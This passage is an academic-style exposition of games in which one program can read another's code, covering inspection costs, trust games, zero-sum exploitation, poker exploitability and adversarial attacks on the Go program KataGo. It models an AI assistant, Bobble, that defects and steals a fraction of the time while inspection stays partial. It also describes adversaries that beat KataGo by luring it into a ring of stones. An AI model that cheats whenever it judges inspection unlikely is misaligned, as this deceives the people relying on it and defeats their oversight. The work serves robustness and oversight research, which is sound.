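This explains why Bobble has to cheat occasionally for the equilibrium to hold, but not why it would. Bobble gets 25 from either kind of assistant, so it has no particular reason to cheat 7 per cent of the time rather than 5. One answer is to treat the 7 per cent as Alice's uncertainty about the company she is dealing with. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer show that information about the leader's move can be valuable in equilibrium even if the leader doesn't randomise, as long as the follower is unsure of the leader's preferences.

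Uncertainty about preferences works better for Alice. Suppose one company in ten is run by crooks who defect whatever happens, and Alice can't tell them apart from the others. Blind trust would give her at most 12.5 on average. If she always inspects and all the other companies cooperate, she gets 15.5. Because of the crooks, she inspects every time, so every company that responds to incentives strictly prefers to be honest, and nobody has to randomise.

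### Cheaper inspection does not mean more inspection

In the equilibrium with trade, Alice inspects five times in six whether the programmer charges $19,000 or $100, because her inspection rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between defecting and not, and Bobble doesn't pay the programmer. When the price falls, Bobble defects less often. Each dollar off the price is worth $1.25 to Alice, since she pays less for the inspection and also meets fewer dishonest assistants.

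Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any game, there is a finite set of prices, called breakpoints, at which the pattern of equilibria can change. Between two neighbouring breakpoints, one can follow an equilibrium in which the reader's strategy stays fixed while the read party's probabilities change linearly with the price. The read party's payoff then stays fixed too. If inspection cost $30,000, Bobble would benefit from simplifying its code to bring the price below $20,000, where trade becomes possible. It would gain nothing from lowering the price further, provided that the two play the equilibrium with trade.

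In small games, two ratios give the probability that the reader looks and the probability that the read party deviates. Suppose the read party usually plays *b*, the reader's reply to *b* is *a*, and the read party is tempted by some other action *d*. The read party gains *g* from *d* if the reader doesn't look and loses *l* if she does. The reader has to look with probability *g*/(*g* + *l*). The read party plays *d* with probability *c*/*h*, where *c* is the price of looking and *h* is the harm that the reader avoids by catching *d*.

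| Game | Gain if unread | Loss if read | How often the reader looks | How often the read party deviates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment game | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | *c*/2 |
| Alice and Bobble | 125 | 25 | 5/6 | *c*/100 |
| Hitchhiker, with costly reading | $1,000 | $999,000 | 1/1,000 | *c*/100 |

The hitchhiker's driver needs to inspect only one traveller in a thousand, because a traveller who cheats to save $1,000 risks losing his life. If each inspection costs her $10, one traveller in ten keeps the money, and she averages $800 instead of $900. She inspects much less often than Alice does but still meets plenty of cheats, because the amount the reader would lose from cheating limits how often it happens.

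So if a court fines Bobble $100,000 whenever Alice catches it, she needs to inspect only half the time, but Bobble still defects 7 per cent of the time and Alice still averages 16.25. If instead Alice lost 200 from a theft rather than 100, Bobble would defect only 3.5 per cent of the time and she would average about 17.1. The larger loss makes her better off because a smaller risk of theft is then enough to make her inspect.

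### Paying Alice to look

If a subsidy exceeds Alice's cost of inspecting, so that *c* is negative, she always inspects, like the subsidised reader in the commitment game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that such a subsidy turns any game of this kind into one of pure commitment with the read party as Stackelberg leader. In this game, Bobble cooperates and the equilibrium without trade no longer exists.

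Bobble could in principle pay for the inspections itself. If it gave Alice $7,100 for each $7,000 inspection, it would keep $17,900 and she would get $25,100. That is better for Bobble than no deal, but it would earn $25,000 in the equilibrium where Alice pays for her own inspections.

In their later paper, Kovařík and colleagues doubt that such a subsidy would work in practice, because Alice would be tempted to have the programmer do a less thorough job and keep the difference. This problem shrinks as the code becomes simpler to inspect, but a less thorough job would always save some effort.

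At the other extreme, a high enough price makes the option to read irrelevant. This always happens when the price exceeds the difference between the reader's best possible payoff and the payoff she can guarantee herself. Alice can get at most 25 and can guarantee herself 0, so the option is irrelevant at any price above 25, though she already stops inspecting at 20.

### Why the leader's advantage survives here

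Economists studied paid observation before anyone applied it to source code. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) examines games in which the follower pays a small fee to see the leader's move. According to the summary in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005), the fee destroys the value of commitment if the players never randomise, but randomising restores it if the fee is low enough. The equilibrium between Alice and Bobble is consistent with this result.

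Randomisation does not always preserve the value of commitment, though. Morgan and Várdy consider contests in which, for example, two pressure groups spend money to influence a law. The chance of winning rises more and more slowly as a group spends more. The first group therefore has a single best amount to spend, whatever it expects about being observed, and it spends that amount for certain rather than randomising. However small the fee for looking, the second group doesn't pay it, and both groups behave as though they were moving simultaneously. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) reports the same loss in standard market models, but also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational.

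Bobble's position is different because it can only honour the deal or steal everything. The table has no slightly dishonest option in between.

Morgan and Várdy also describe a case, which they call a tournament, where the follower has a lasting reason to look. She can pay to see the leader's result, which depends on both effort and luck. A long jumper may know exactly how hard her rival tried and still want to know how far he jumped. If the fee is small, she pays it, and the leader keeps the whole advantage of moving first.

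Kovařík and colleagues have a variant of the trust game with two incompatible ways to cooperate. Alice and the assistant, Bobble, each get 25 if she picks the way Bobble uses, and each lose 999 if she picks the other. Suppose Bobble is always honest but chooses between the two ways by tossing a coin. Guessing is too risky for Alice, so she pays 7 to inspect every time and nets 18, while Bobble gets 25. Always inspecting is stable here because Alice needs to learn which way Bobble uses even when it is honest, and her inspections leave Bobble no opportunity to defect.

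### Games in which inspection helps both sides

Kovařík and colleagues call a game a *generalised trust game* if letting the read party make a pure commitment is sure to leave both players strictly better off than in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. Alice and Bobble's game qualifies, because commitment gives each of them 25 and the original equilibria give them nothing. The hitchhiker's game also qualifies. The commitment game doesn't, because commitment there halves the reader's payoff.

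They prove that in every generalised trust game, if reading is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than any equilibrium without reading. The theorem's one condition is that if the reader has several equally good responses to an action, the read party must get the same payoff from each of them.

The proof generalises the calculation for Alice and Bobble. Let *b* be the read party's best commitment and *a* the reader's best response to it, and suppose for simplicity that *b* is unique.

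1. The pair (*a*, *b*) can't be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because it is strictly better for both players than all of those. The reader is already best-responding, so the read party must have some action *d* that pays it more than *b* does when the reader plays *a*.
2. If the reader sees *d* and responds to it, the read party gets less than it gets from *b*, because *b* is its best commitment. So *d* is a gamble on not being seen, and some probability of reading makes the gamble exactly fair. If several actions are tempting, the reader looks often enough to deter the most tempting one.
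3. The reader must want to change her response when she sees *d*. If *a* were also a best response to *d*, the condition on ties would mean that *d* paid the read party just as well when seen, which contradicts the previous step. Catching *d* is therefore worth something to her, and a small probability of *d*, proportional to *c*, makes reading worth its price.
4. As *c* approaches zero, the probability of *d* does too, and both payoffs approach those from (*a*, *b*). Since those are strictly better than every old equilibrium, the new payoffs are better as well once *c* is small enough.

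How low the inspection cost must be depends on the terms that the read party can demand. Alice's share of $25,000 assumes that an honest assistant splits the profit evenly. Suppose Bobble could also build an assistant that keeps $49,000 of the $50,000 for the company. Alice would still accept it after an inspection, because $1,000 is better than nothing, so Bobble would never choose the even split when there was any chance of a deal. The game is still a generalised trust game, and the theorem still applies. But Alice now has so little to gain that the equilibrium with trade exists only if inspection costs less than about $990. If it costs $7,000, there is no trade, and Bobble loses the whole $25,000 because it had the option of taking more.

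That limits the result's practical use. It guarantees that cheap inspection can help both sides, but a leader who can set the terms, like the traveller who offers $101, will leave the reader very little. It also guarantees only that a better equilibrium exists, so the players in the original Alice and Bobble game may still end up in the one where Alice walks out.

### How hard it is to work out the effect

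Kovařík and colleagues show that a computer can quickly work out the effect of reading, even in large games, under two conditions. The game must have *generic payoffs*, meaning that the numbers contain no coincidences that random draws would never produce, and the price of reading must be above zero but below the first breakpoint. An algorithm can then find all the equilibria in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table. No comparably fast method is known for finding the equilibria of ordinary two-player games.

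When reading costs little, every equilibrium takes one of two simple forms. Either each player always takes the same action, or the reader randomizes between reading and one fixed action while the read party randomizes between one usual action and one deviation. The algorithm first finds the reader's best response (a row) to each of the read party's actions (the columns). For each row, it keeps only the column the read party likes best among those to which that row is the best response. Each surviving pair has at most two deviations worth considering, so a table with a thousand rows and a thousand columns yields at most 2,000 candidates. The algorithm then solves a two-by-two game for each candidate and checks that neither player would gain by doing something else.

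Without generic payoffs, it is much harder to tell whether reading helps. Kovařík and colleagues ask whether reading creates a new equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every old one. They prove that this question is *co-NP-hard* in general, so an efficient method for answering it in all games would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

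The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a given game has an equilibrium that gives the first player more than some amount *X*, which is already known to be hard. Kovařík and colleagues embed this game in a larger one where the first player is the reader. Without reading, the players end up playing the original game. With reading, they avoid it, the reader gets exactly *X*, and the read party gets more than it could in the original game. Reading therefore helps both players exactly when the original game has no equilibrium that gives the reader more than *X*, so anyone who could always tell whether reading helps could also solve the hard problem.

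Kovařík and colleagues conclude that for generic payoffs one can efficiently determine whether reading is beneficial. This is somewhat too optimistic, because the fast algorithm finds the equilibria with reading, and a comparison also needs the equilibria without it, which may be as hard to find as ever. The problem is easier for somebody in Alice's position, since she knows what she gets now and only has to compare the new equilibria with that.

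## Guessing games, poker, Go and a password: when being read invites exploitation

Inspection helps both Alice and Bobble because they can make a deal. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so no deal can help both, and the reader can only use what she learns against the read party.

Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a guessing game in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to *N*. If the numbers match, the read party pays the reader 1; otherwise, the reader pays the read party 1. They call the game unfair because a blind guess is usually wrong.

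Suppose first that *N* = 10 and neither program can read the other. If the read party picks its number uniformly at random, any guess matches one time in ten, so the read party's average payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the reader picks her guess the same way, she loses 0.8 on average whatever number the read party picks. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

With exact-action reading, the reader learns the number and matches it every time, so the read party gets −1. With distribution-only reading, the reader learns only that all ten numbers are equally likely, so any guess matches one time in ten and the read party still averages 0.8.

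### Why a good random draw is safe to reveal

With a uniform draw, the read party earns 0.8 against every possible guess, even if the guesser knows exactly how the draw is made, so it has to hide the number but not the method.

John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 says that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy like this for each player. If *u*(*σ*, *τ*) is the read party's average payoff when it plays the mixture *σ* and the reader plays the mixture *τ*, then

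max over *σ* of min over *τ* of *u*(*σ*, *τ*) = min over *τ* of max over *σ* of *u*(*σ*, *τ*).

The left side is the read party's payoff when it commits first and the reader replies in the way that hurts it most. The right side is its payoff when the reader commits first. The two are equal, so a player who may randomise loses nothing by going first. In the guessing game both sides are 0.8. If the players had to commit to definite numbers instead of randomising, the left side would be −1 and the right side +1, because whoever moved second would win.

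The protection depends on how evenly the numbers are drawn. A reader who knows the probabilities will guess the likeliest number, so if that number has probability *m*, the read party gets 1 − 2*m*. For example, a generator that produces 7 one time in five lowers the read party's payoff from 0.8 to 0.6.

It also matters whether the robot or its owner makes the random choice. In their later paper, Kovařík and colleagues compare two ways for Bob to play rock-paper-scissors through a robot that Alice can read. If the robot picks its action at random when it plays, Alice learns nothing useful from distribution-only reading. Bob could instead pick at random between three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. He would then have made the random choice before Alice reads the code, so the same kind of reading would show her which action she will face.

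### Reading never helps the read party in a zero-sum game

Kovařík and colleagues prove that the guessing game is typical of zero-sum games. Suppose a zero-sum game's equilibrium gives the reader *v* and the read party −*v*, and the reader can now learn the exact action the read party will take, in return for a deduction from its own payoff. Whatever the size of the deduction, the reader gets at least *v* and the read party at most −*v* in every equilibrium of the new game.

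The reader can guarantee herself *v* by ignoring the offer and playing her old strategy. The read party gets at most −*v* whether or not she looks. If she doesn't look, she plays a best response to its probabilities, which earns her at least *v*. If she looks, she can choose the best reply to each action separately, which leaves the read party with the same or less. Its average payoff across the two cases therefore can't exceed −*v*.

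In the guessing game, reading raises the reader's payoff from −0.8 to 1 before she pays for it, so she will pay up to 1.8. Below that price she reads every time, whereas Alice could skip some of her inspections of Bobble's assistant. The read party in the guessing game has no equivalent of honest behavior to commit to, because it loses with any number the reader sees. At a price of 1.7, the reader ends up with −0.7, only 0.1 better than without reading, and the read party drops from 0.8 to −1.

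Distribution-only reading is harmless in any zero-sum game. The read party can play its equilibrium mixture and guarantee itself −*v*. The reader then gets at most *v* minus whatever she spends on reading, and she can get *v* without reading. So if she has to spend anything to read, she never does.

### What private randomness guarantees

Part of this protection carries over to games that are not zero-sum. Suppose the simultaneous game has an equilibrium in which the reader plays the mixture *τ*, the leader plays the mixture *σ*, and the leader's average payoff is *w*. Now let the leader commit in code to playing *σ* using private randomness.

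1. In the old equilibrium, *τ* was a best response to *σ*, so every action that the reader played with positive probability was a best response to *σ*.
2. The leader's payoff *w* was an average over those actions. At least one of them therefore gives the leader *w* or more.
3. The reader now chooses among her best responses to *σ*. If she breaks ties in the leader's favour, she picks one that gives the leader at least *w*.

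The leader may do even better with another mixture, so its best mixed commitment is worth at least as much to it as its best equilibrium in the simultaneous game. Von Stengel and Zamir prove a more general version of this result.

In the commitment game from the beginning, the read party gets 1 in simultaneous play and 2 if it commits to R. It can get more by committing to a mixture. Suppose it commits to playing L with probability *q* and R otherwise. The reader gets 1 − *q* from U and 2*q* from D, so U is a best response as long as *q* is at most 1/3. The read party gets 2 + *q* when the reader plays U. At *q* = 1/3 that is 2.33, while the reader's payoff falls to 0.67, from 1 under the pure commitment.

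If the read party plays L exactly 1/3 of the time, the reader is indifferent between U and D, and if she chose D the read party would get only 0.33. It can avoid this by playing L slightly less often, 33 per cent of the time, which makes U strictly better for her and barely lowers its own payoff. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the reader breaks ties in the leader's favour because a leader can usually bring this about with a small adjustment. But if the reader gets the same payoff whatever she does, no adjustment gives her a reason to choose the reply the leader wants.

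The same calculation works in larger games. For each of the reader's actions, we find the leader's best mixture among those that make that action a best response, then choose the mixture that gives the leader the highest payoff. *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) showed that a computer can do this quickly for any two-player game given as a payoff table.

A leader limited to pure commitments has no such guarantee. In the guessing game, the most it can get by committing to a single number is −1, compared with 0.8 in simultaneous play. The same problem affects a leader who randomises if the reader can see the exact action drawn, because the reader then responds as if the leader had committed to that action.

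### Poker: a strategy that anyone can look up

In a real game, someone first has to find the right probabilities. Researchers measure how far a program falls short by its *exploitability*, which *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines as how much a best-responding opponent wins beyond the value of the game. In the guessing game, exploitability is 0 for a uniform draw and 1.8 for a fixed number.

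Poker players have to randomise, because an opponent who knew exactly when they bluffed would call every bluff. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presented Cepheus, a program for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Cepheus learned by a version of *counterfactual regret minimisation*. A program using this method plays against itself, works out at each decision how much better the other actions would have done, and shifts probability towards those that would have done better. In two-player zero-sum games, the method approaches an equilibrium.

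The exploitability of Cepheus is just under one thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets made before the deal) per hand. With a big blind of $10, an opponent who knew the strategy perfectly would win about one cent a hand. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 times as much. The team estimates that even a lifetime of full-time play would not be enough to show with statistical confidence that Cepheus is imperfect.

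In 2015 the team put the strategy on a website where anyone can look up how often Cepheus bets, calls or folds with given cards. This is distribution-only reading, since the website doesn't reveal Cepheus's cards in a particular hand or the outcome of its next random draw. The exploitability figure is calculated for an opponent who knows the whole strategy, so studying the website can't help anyone win more than that on average.

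### Go: a strong program with a hole in it

Go differs from poker because both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance. In such a game some deterministic strategy is optimal, so a perfect Go program could safely publish its code even if it never randomized. But Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, and nobody can compute perfect play or measure exactly how exploitable a strong program is. Researchers can only estimate exploitability by training an attacker and seeing how often it wins.

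Wang and colleagues did this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search then looks ahead from there. The attackers could not see the network's weights, but they could feed it any position and see its output.

This access was one-way. KataGo's search models its opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo does, while the adversary's search took KataGo's replies from KataGo's network. The adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, first weaker ones and then stronger ones, and learned only from its own moves.

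The first adversary needed 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

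They then trained another adversary, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, and found a deeper flaw. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

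Secrecy would have given other programs little protection, because an attacker can study an open program and use what it learns against a closed one. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never queried. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90 per cent of games.

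These results don't fully show how much of the adversary's success came from reading KataGo's network and how much from practising against a fixed copy of it. A later adversary won 81 per cent of its games with search but only 13 per cent without it. Turning off the search removed both the queries to the victim's network and the adversary's ability to look ahead, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

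### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start a small share of its training games. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training against the patched program, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tried two others. For the first, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program on a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They did this because some people blamed the flaw on KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly picks up local patterns.

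They then trained adversaries against each defended program. The table gives some of the results. The figures for the first two programs come from Wang and colleagues, and the 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research published by FAR.AI, the institute where several of the researchers worked.

| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
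|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

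The win rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. Every defended program still lost a substantial share of its games to an adversary trained against it, although the defences did make attacks harder. One adversary was trained with less than 5 per cent of the compute used for the program from the nine-round defence. It won 81 per cent of games when that program searched 512 positions per move, but 4 per cent when the program searched 4,096.

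Most of these attacks are variants of the old one. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the attack just described and the one on the vision transformer both still rely on a ring of stones. Humans find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on one kind of ring did not reliably protect it against the others. One weakness was entirely new. The December 2023 version of KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and an adversary that exploited this won 91 per cent of games at 512 positions per move.

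Tseng and colleagues found that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack. But each repaired version of KataGo is a new commitment, which the attacker can study before responding. They suggest a program that keeps updating while an adversary tries to learn its weaknesses, so that the attacker no longer faces a fixed target. They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with training methods that aim for an equilibrium, as the method behind Cepheus does.

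In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) took another approach and combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 recorded games by Wang and colleagues' adversary, the attack's probability of success fell from 70 per cent with a purely convolutional network to 24 per cent with the mixed one. This is encouraging, but recorded games are a fixed attack, and earlier defences also handled fixed attacks well.

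KataGo gained support for transformer networks in 2026. They play better with the same amount of computation, but the vision transformer's defeats are a reason to doubt that the change will remove the flaw. Even if new adversaries stopped winning, that would be weaker evidence of robustness than there is for Cepheus. Failed attacks on a Go program show only that nobody has found a successful one yet, whereas Cepheus's exploitability has a calculated upper limit.

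### A password that stops a good project

In zero-sum games the reader gains what the read party loses, apart from the payoff deducted for reading. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a game in which both lose. Alice proposes a joint business to Bob. If he accepts, the business succeeds and each gets 100. Bob then puts his profit in an account with a four-letter password. Alice can leave the account alone or guess the password once. If she guesses right, she gets 200 in total and Bob gets −10 for his wasted time. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail and gets −999, while Bob gets 123. If Bob declines the business or Alice never proposes it, both get 0.

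Alice gains from guessing the password only if 200*p* − 999(1 − *p*) is more than 100, where *p* is her chance of being right, which requires *p* to be above about 92 per cent. With 456,976 possible passwords, a blind guess has far too little chance of being right. So if neither program can read the other, Bob accepts, Alice leaves the account alone, and each gets 100.

Now suppose Alice can learn Bob's password by exact-action reading at a price *c*. Once the money is in the account, reading the password lets her take 200 instead of 100, so she reads it and steals whenever *c* is below 100. Bob foresees this and turns the project down, so both get 0. Alice would like to promise not to look, but Bob can't read her program, and she would break the promise once he accepted.

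If Alice has to decide whether to read before she knows Bob's answer, the outcome is slightly better. She won't pay to read somebody who always refuses, and if she never reads, Bob should accept. In equilibrium he accepts with probability *c*/100 and she reads ten times in eleven. At a price of 7, he accepts 7 per cent of the time. Alice averages 7 and Bob averages 0, whereas each would get 100 if she couldn't read him.

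One remedy is to make reading expensive, but that also removes its benefits. Kovařík and colleagues show this with a game in which Alice first decides whether to trust Bob. If she does, he chooses between the joint project and an unfair guessing game with stakes of 150 and so many numbers that a blind guess almost never succeeds. Either of them can also walk away with nothing. If Alice can't read Bob, he would choose the guessing game, so she walks away. If she can read him for free, he would lose either game, so he walks away.

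At a price of 101, reading costs slightly more than Alice could gain by stealing the project's profit, but much less than she could gain in the guessing game. There is then an equilibrium in which Bob nearly always chooses the project and Alice reads about a quarter of the time. She averages almost 100 and he averages over 70. (Kovařík and colleagues have Bob choose the guessing game once in 400 times, but with the payoffs they give, Alice is indifferent about reading only if he chooses it once in 200.)

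Private randomness solves the password problem at any price of reading. In their later paper, Kovařík and colleagues let Bob's program generate a random password that Alice cannot predict. With distribution-only reading, Alice learns only that every password is equally likely, so she leaves the account alone, Bob accepts, and each gets 100 again. They also prove that in some games distribution-only reading allows an outcome better for both players than any equilibrium without reading, while exact-action reading does not. Their proof adds such a password to a trust game, although in simpler trust games the same private randomness is an obstacle.

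The password doesn't have to be very random. Alice needs to be about 92 per cent sure of it before she will risk jail, so a fair coin toss between two passwords would deter her. In the guessing game, by contrast, any bias lowers the read party's expected payoff. But Bob's program has to draw the password itself, out of Alice's sight, because if Bob picks a random password beforehand and types it into the code, she can read it there.

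## The same trust game when the read program rolls private dice

Private randomness can prevent a deal in a plain trust game, even though a random password protects Bob's profit and makes his deal with Alice possible. Kovařík and colleagues show this in their later paper, using a game that differs from Alice and Bobble's only in its numbers. Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000, which his robot will invest. If the robot cooperates, it makes a $40,000 profit, which Alice and Bob split evenly. If it defects, it steals the loan. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

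| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice can pay $2,000 to read Bob's robot before she decides. Because the robot can roll private dice, she learns only how likely it is to cooperate. If reading it revealed its exact action, the equilibrium would look like the one with Bobble, and Alice and Bob would average 17.6 and 20.

### How the deal unravels

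Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates, and Alice plans to read it. If a robot cooperates with probability *q*, trusting it gives her

20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 120*q* − 100.

If the robot is honest 99 per cent of the time, trusting it gives Alice 18.8 on average, so she still trusts it despite the one per cent risk. Bob's average rises from 20 to 20.8, so he prefers this slightly dishonest robot. He gains more by lowering the probability further. At 85 per cent, Bob averages 32, and trusting the robot gives Alice an average of exactly 2, which just covers what she paid to read it.

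Bob has no reason to stop there. By the time Alice sees the probability, she has already spent the $2,000 and can't recover it, so she only compares trusting with walking out. Trusting is at least as good as walking out if *q* is at least 100/120, or 83.3 per cent. At that threshold, Bob gets 33.3, and Alice breaks even on the loan but loses the $2,000 she spent on reading.

Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't read. Bob then does best to send a robot that always defects, so Alice walks out and both get 0.

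Bobble kept Alice interested in inspecting by occasionally supplying a dishonest assistant, but that doesn't work here. If Alice sometimes reads, Bob has only two robots worth sending. One cooperates 83.3 per cent of the time, which is the best he can do with a robot she would trust. The other always defects, which is the best he can do with a robot she would reject. She gains nothing on average by lending to the first or by refusing to lend to the second. She would also gain nothing by refusing without reading, so she won't read even if it costs only a dollar.

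### Why a stronger leader gets less

With exact-action reading, Bob can only commit to being honest or to stealing everything. Private dice let him choose any point in between, which gives him the full power of a Stackelberg leader. He uses it to take all the gains from the deal, which removes Alice's reason to pay for reading. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side has to spend money before a deal and the other can then set terms without regard to that expense.

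Private dice let the read program lower the amount it pays on average. Parfit's hitchhiker can't change the $1,000 fare, but his program could pay it only one time in ten. The driver would then collect $100 on average, which just covers her fuel and time. If reading the program cost her even a cent, she would leave him in the desert.

The extra power does help Bob if reading is free, because Alice is then willing to read. He gets about $33,300, compared with the $20,000 an honest robot would earn him. If reading costs $2,000, he could pay Alice $2,100 each time she reads. She would then always read, and he would keep about $31,200. The earlier doubt about subsidies applies here too.

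Alice would like to announce that she rejects any robot that cooperates less than 95 per cent of the time. If Bob believed her, he would send a 95 per cent robot, and she would average 12 and he would average 24. But the threat isn't credible, because if she found an 84 per cent robot, she would get 0.8 by trusting it and nothing by walking out.

### When the program sees the reader's move

Kovařík and colleagues prove that costly distribution-only reading cannot help both players in any finite two-player game where the read program sees the reader's move before it acts. This includes the hitchhiker's game, because the traveller knows when he has reached town, and the trust game, because the robot's action only matters once it has the money.

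The theorem's only condition is that the program never picks a response when another would be better for both players. So after any move by Alice, whatever is better for Bob is worse for her.

Let *v* be the most Alice can guarantee herself however the program responds. In the trust game, *v* is 0. Take any program Bob might send, and let *a* be the move Alice would make after reading it. Bob can change the program in two ways without losing anything.

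1. If Alice makes any move other than *a*, the program now gives the response that is best for Bob and therefore worst for her. None of these moves can then give her more than *v*.
2. If Alice makes the move *a*, the program now randomises among its responses so that she gets exactly *v*. She still has no better move, and Bob keeps the rest.

If the original program gave Alice more than *v*, these changes would make Bob strictly better off, so he would never have sent it. Alice therefore gets at most *v* minus the cost of reading if she reads. She can get *v* without reading, so she never reads in equilibrium.

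### Adding partial trust

The first of these changes is possible only if the program can tell Alice's moves apart. Kovařík and colleagues therefore give her a safer way to invest that the robot cannot distinguish from full trust. For example, she might secretly register her business in a country with higher taxes and more secure banks. This lowers the profit but limits what the robot can steal.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
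|---|---|---|
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |

Full trust still gives Alice 120*q* − 100. Partial trust gives her

10*q* − 25(1 − *q*) = 35*q* − 25.

The two are equal when 85*q* = 75, so *q* is 75/85, or 88.2 per cent. (The paper prints 88.3.) If Bob's robot cooperates less often than this, Alice switches to partial trust, and Bob's average drops from 29.4 to less than half that. The table shows how Alice responds to different robots after reading them. Her payoffs leave out the cost of reading.

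| How often the robot cooperates | Alice's response | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Full trust | 20 | 20 |
| 88.2% | Full trust | 5.9 | 29.4 |
| 71.4% | Partial trust | 0 | 14.3 |
| 0% | Walk out | 0 | 0 |

Bob now prefers to stop at 88.2 per cent, which leaves Alice 5.9 and lets her recover the cost of reading. She still won't read if she is sure which robot Bob has sent, so in equilibrium he varies it. He sends the 88.2 per cent robot 92 per cent of the time and a robot that always defects 8 per cent of the time. Alice reads 9/29 (31 per cent) of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. When she reads, she fully trusts the first robot and walks out on the second.

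Her expected payoff is 0.92 × 5.88 − 0.08 × 25 if she trusts partially without reading, and 0.92 × 5.88 − 2 if she reads. Both equal 3.4, so she is indifferent between them. Bob averages 17.2 with either robot, but would get only 14.3 from one that cooperates 71.4 per cent of the time. Both players therefore profit from a deal that neither would make without reading.

As with Bobble, a lower price of reading doesn't change how often Alice reads, but it makes Bob send the always-defecting robot less often. This equilibrium exists only if reading costs less than about $4,760, whereas in the plain trust game with exact-action reading, trade is still possible up to a price of about $16,700.

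Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version for games with any number of levels of trust. If reading lowers the reader's payoff only slightly, there is an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that the read party gains enough from full trust and some lower level of trust offers the reader a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does. Here the reader risks 25 to gain 10 with partial trust, and 100 to gain 20 with full trust.

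So merely lending half the money wouldn't help Alice, because she would risk 50 to gain 10, the same ratio as for the whole loan. Both loans break even when the robot cooperates 83.3 per cent of the time, and Bob could lower its cooperation to that level as before. Alice also has to keep her use of the safer banks secret. If the robot could detect it, it could defect whenever she used them, and partial trust would be worthless to her.

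### Trust combined with coordination

Reading can also help if Alice and Bob must first agree on what to do together. In a pure coordination game, where the players only need to choose the same option, distribution-only reading can prevent the worst mismatches, but the players do no better than they would by agreeing on a good option. Kovařík and colleagues show that this kind of reading can help more when the players also have a trust problem.

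In the example, Alice and Bob each choose one of two projects or stay out. A player who stays out gets 1. If they choose different projects, both get 0. If they choose the same one, they play a trust game in which Alice can still pull out, which would leave Bob with a large loss.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 20, 20 | −99, 40 |
| **Pull out of the first project** | 9, −99 | 9, −99 |
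| **Pull out of the second project** | 10, −99 | 10, −99 |

If neither program could read the other, Bob would be tempted to defect in either project, so Alice would pull out. Bob would foresee this and stay out, so Alice would too, and each would get 1.

When Alice can read Bob's robot, he again makes it as dishonest as she will tolerate. She can always pull out and get 9 in the first project or 10 in the second, so he has to leave her at least that much. His robot can defect about 9 per cent of the time in the first project and 8 per cent in the second. Bob would average 21.8 in the first project and 21.7 in the second, so he slightly prefers the first, while Alice prefers the second because it gives her 10.

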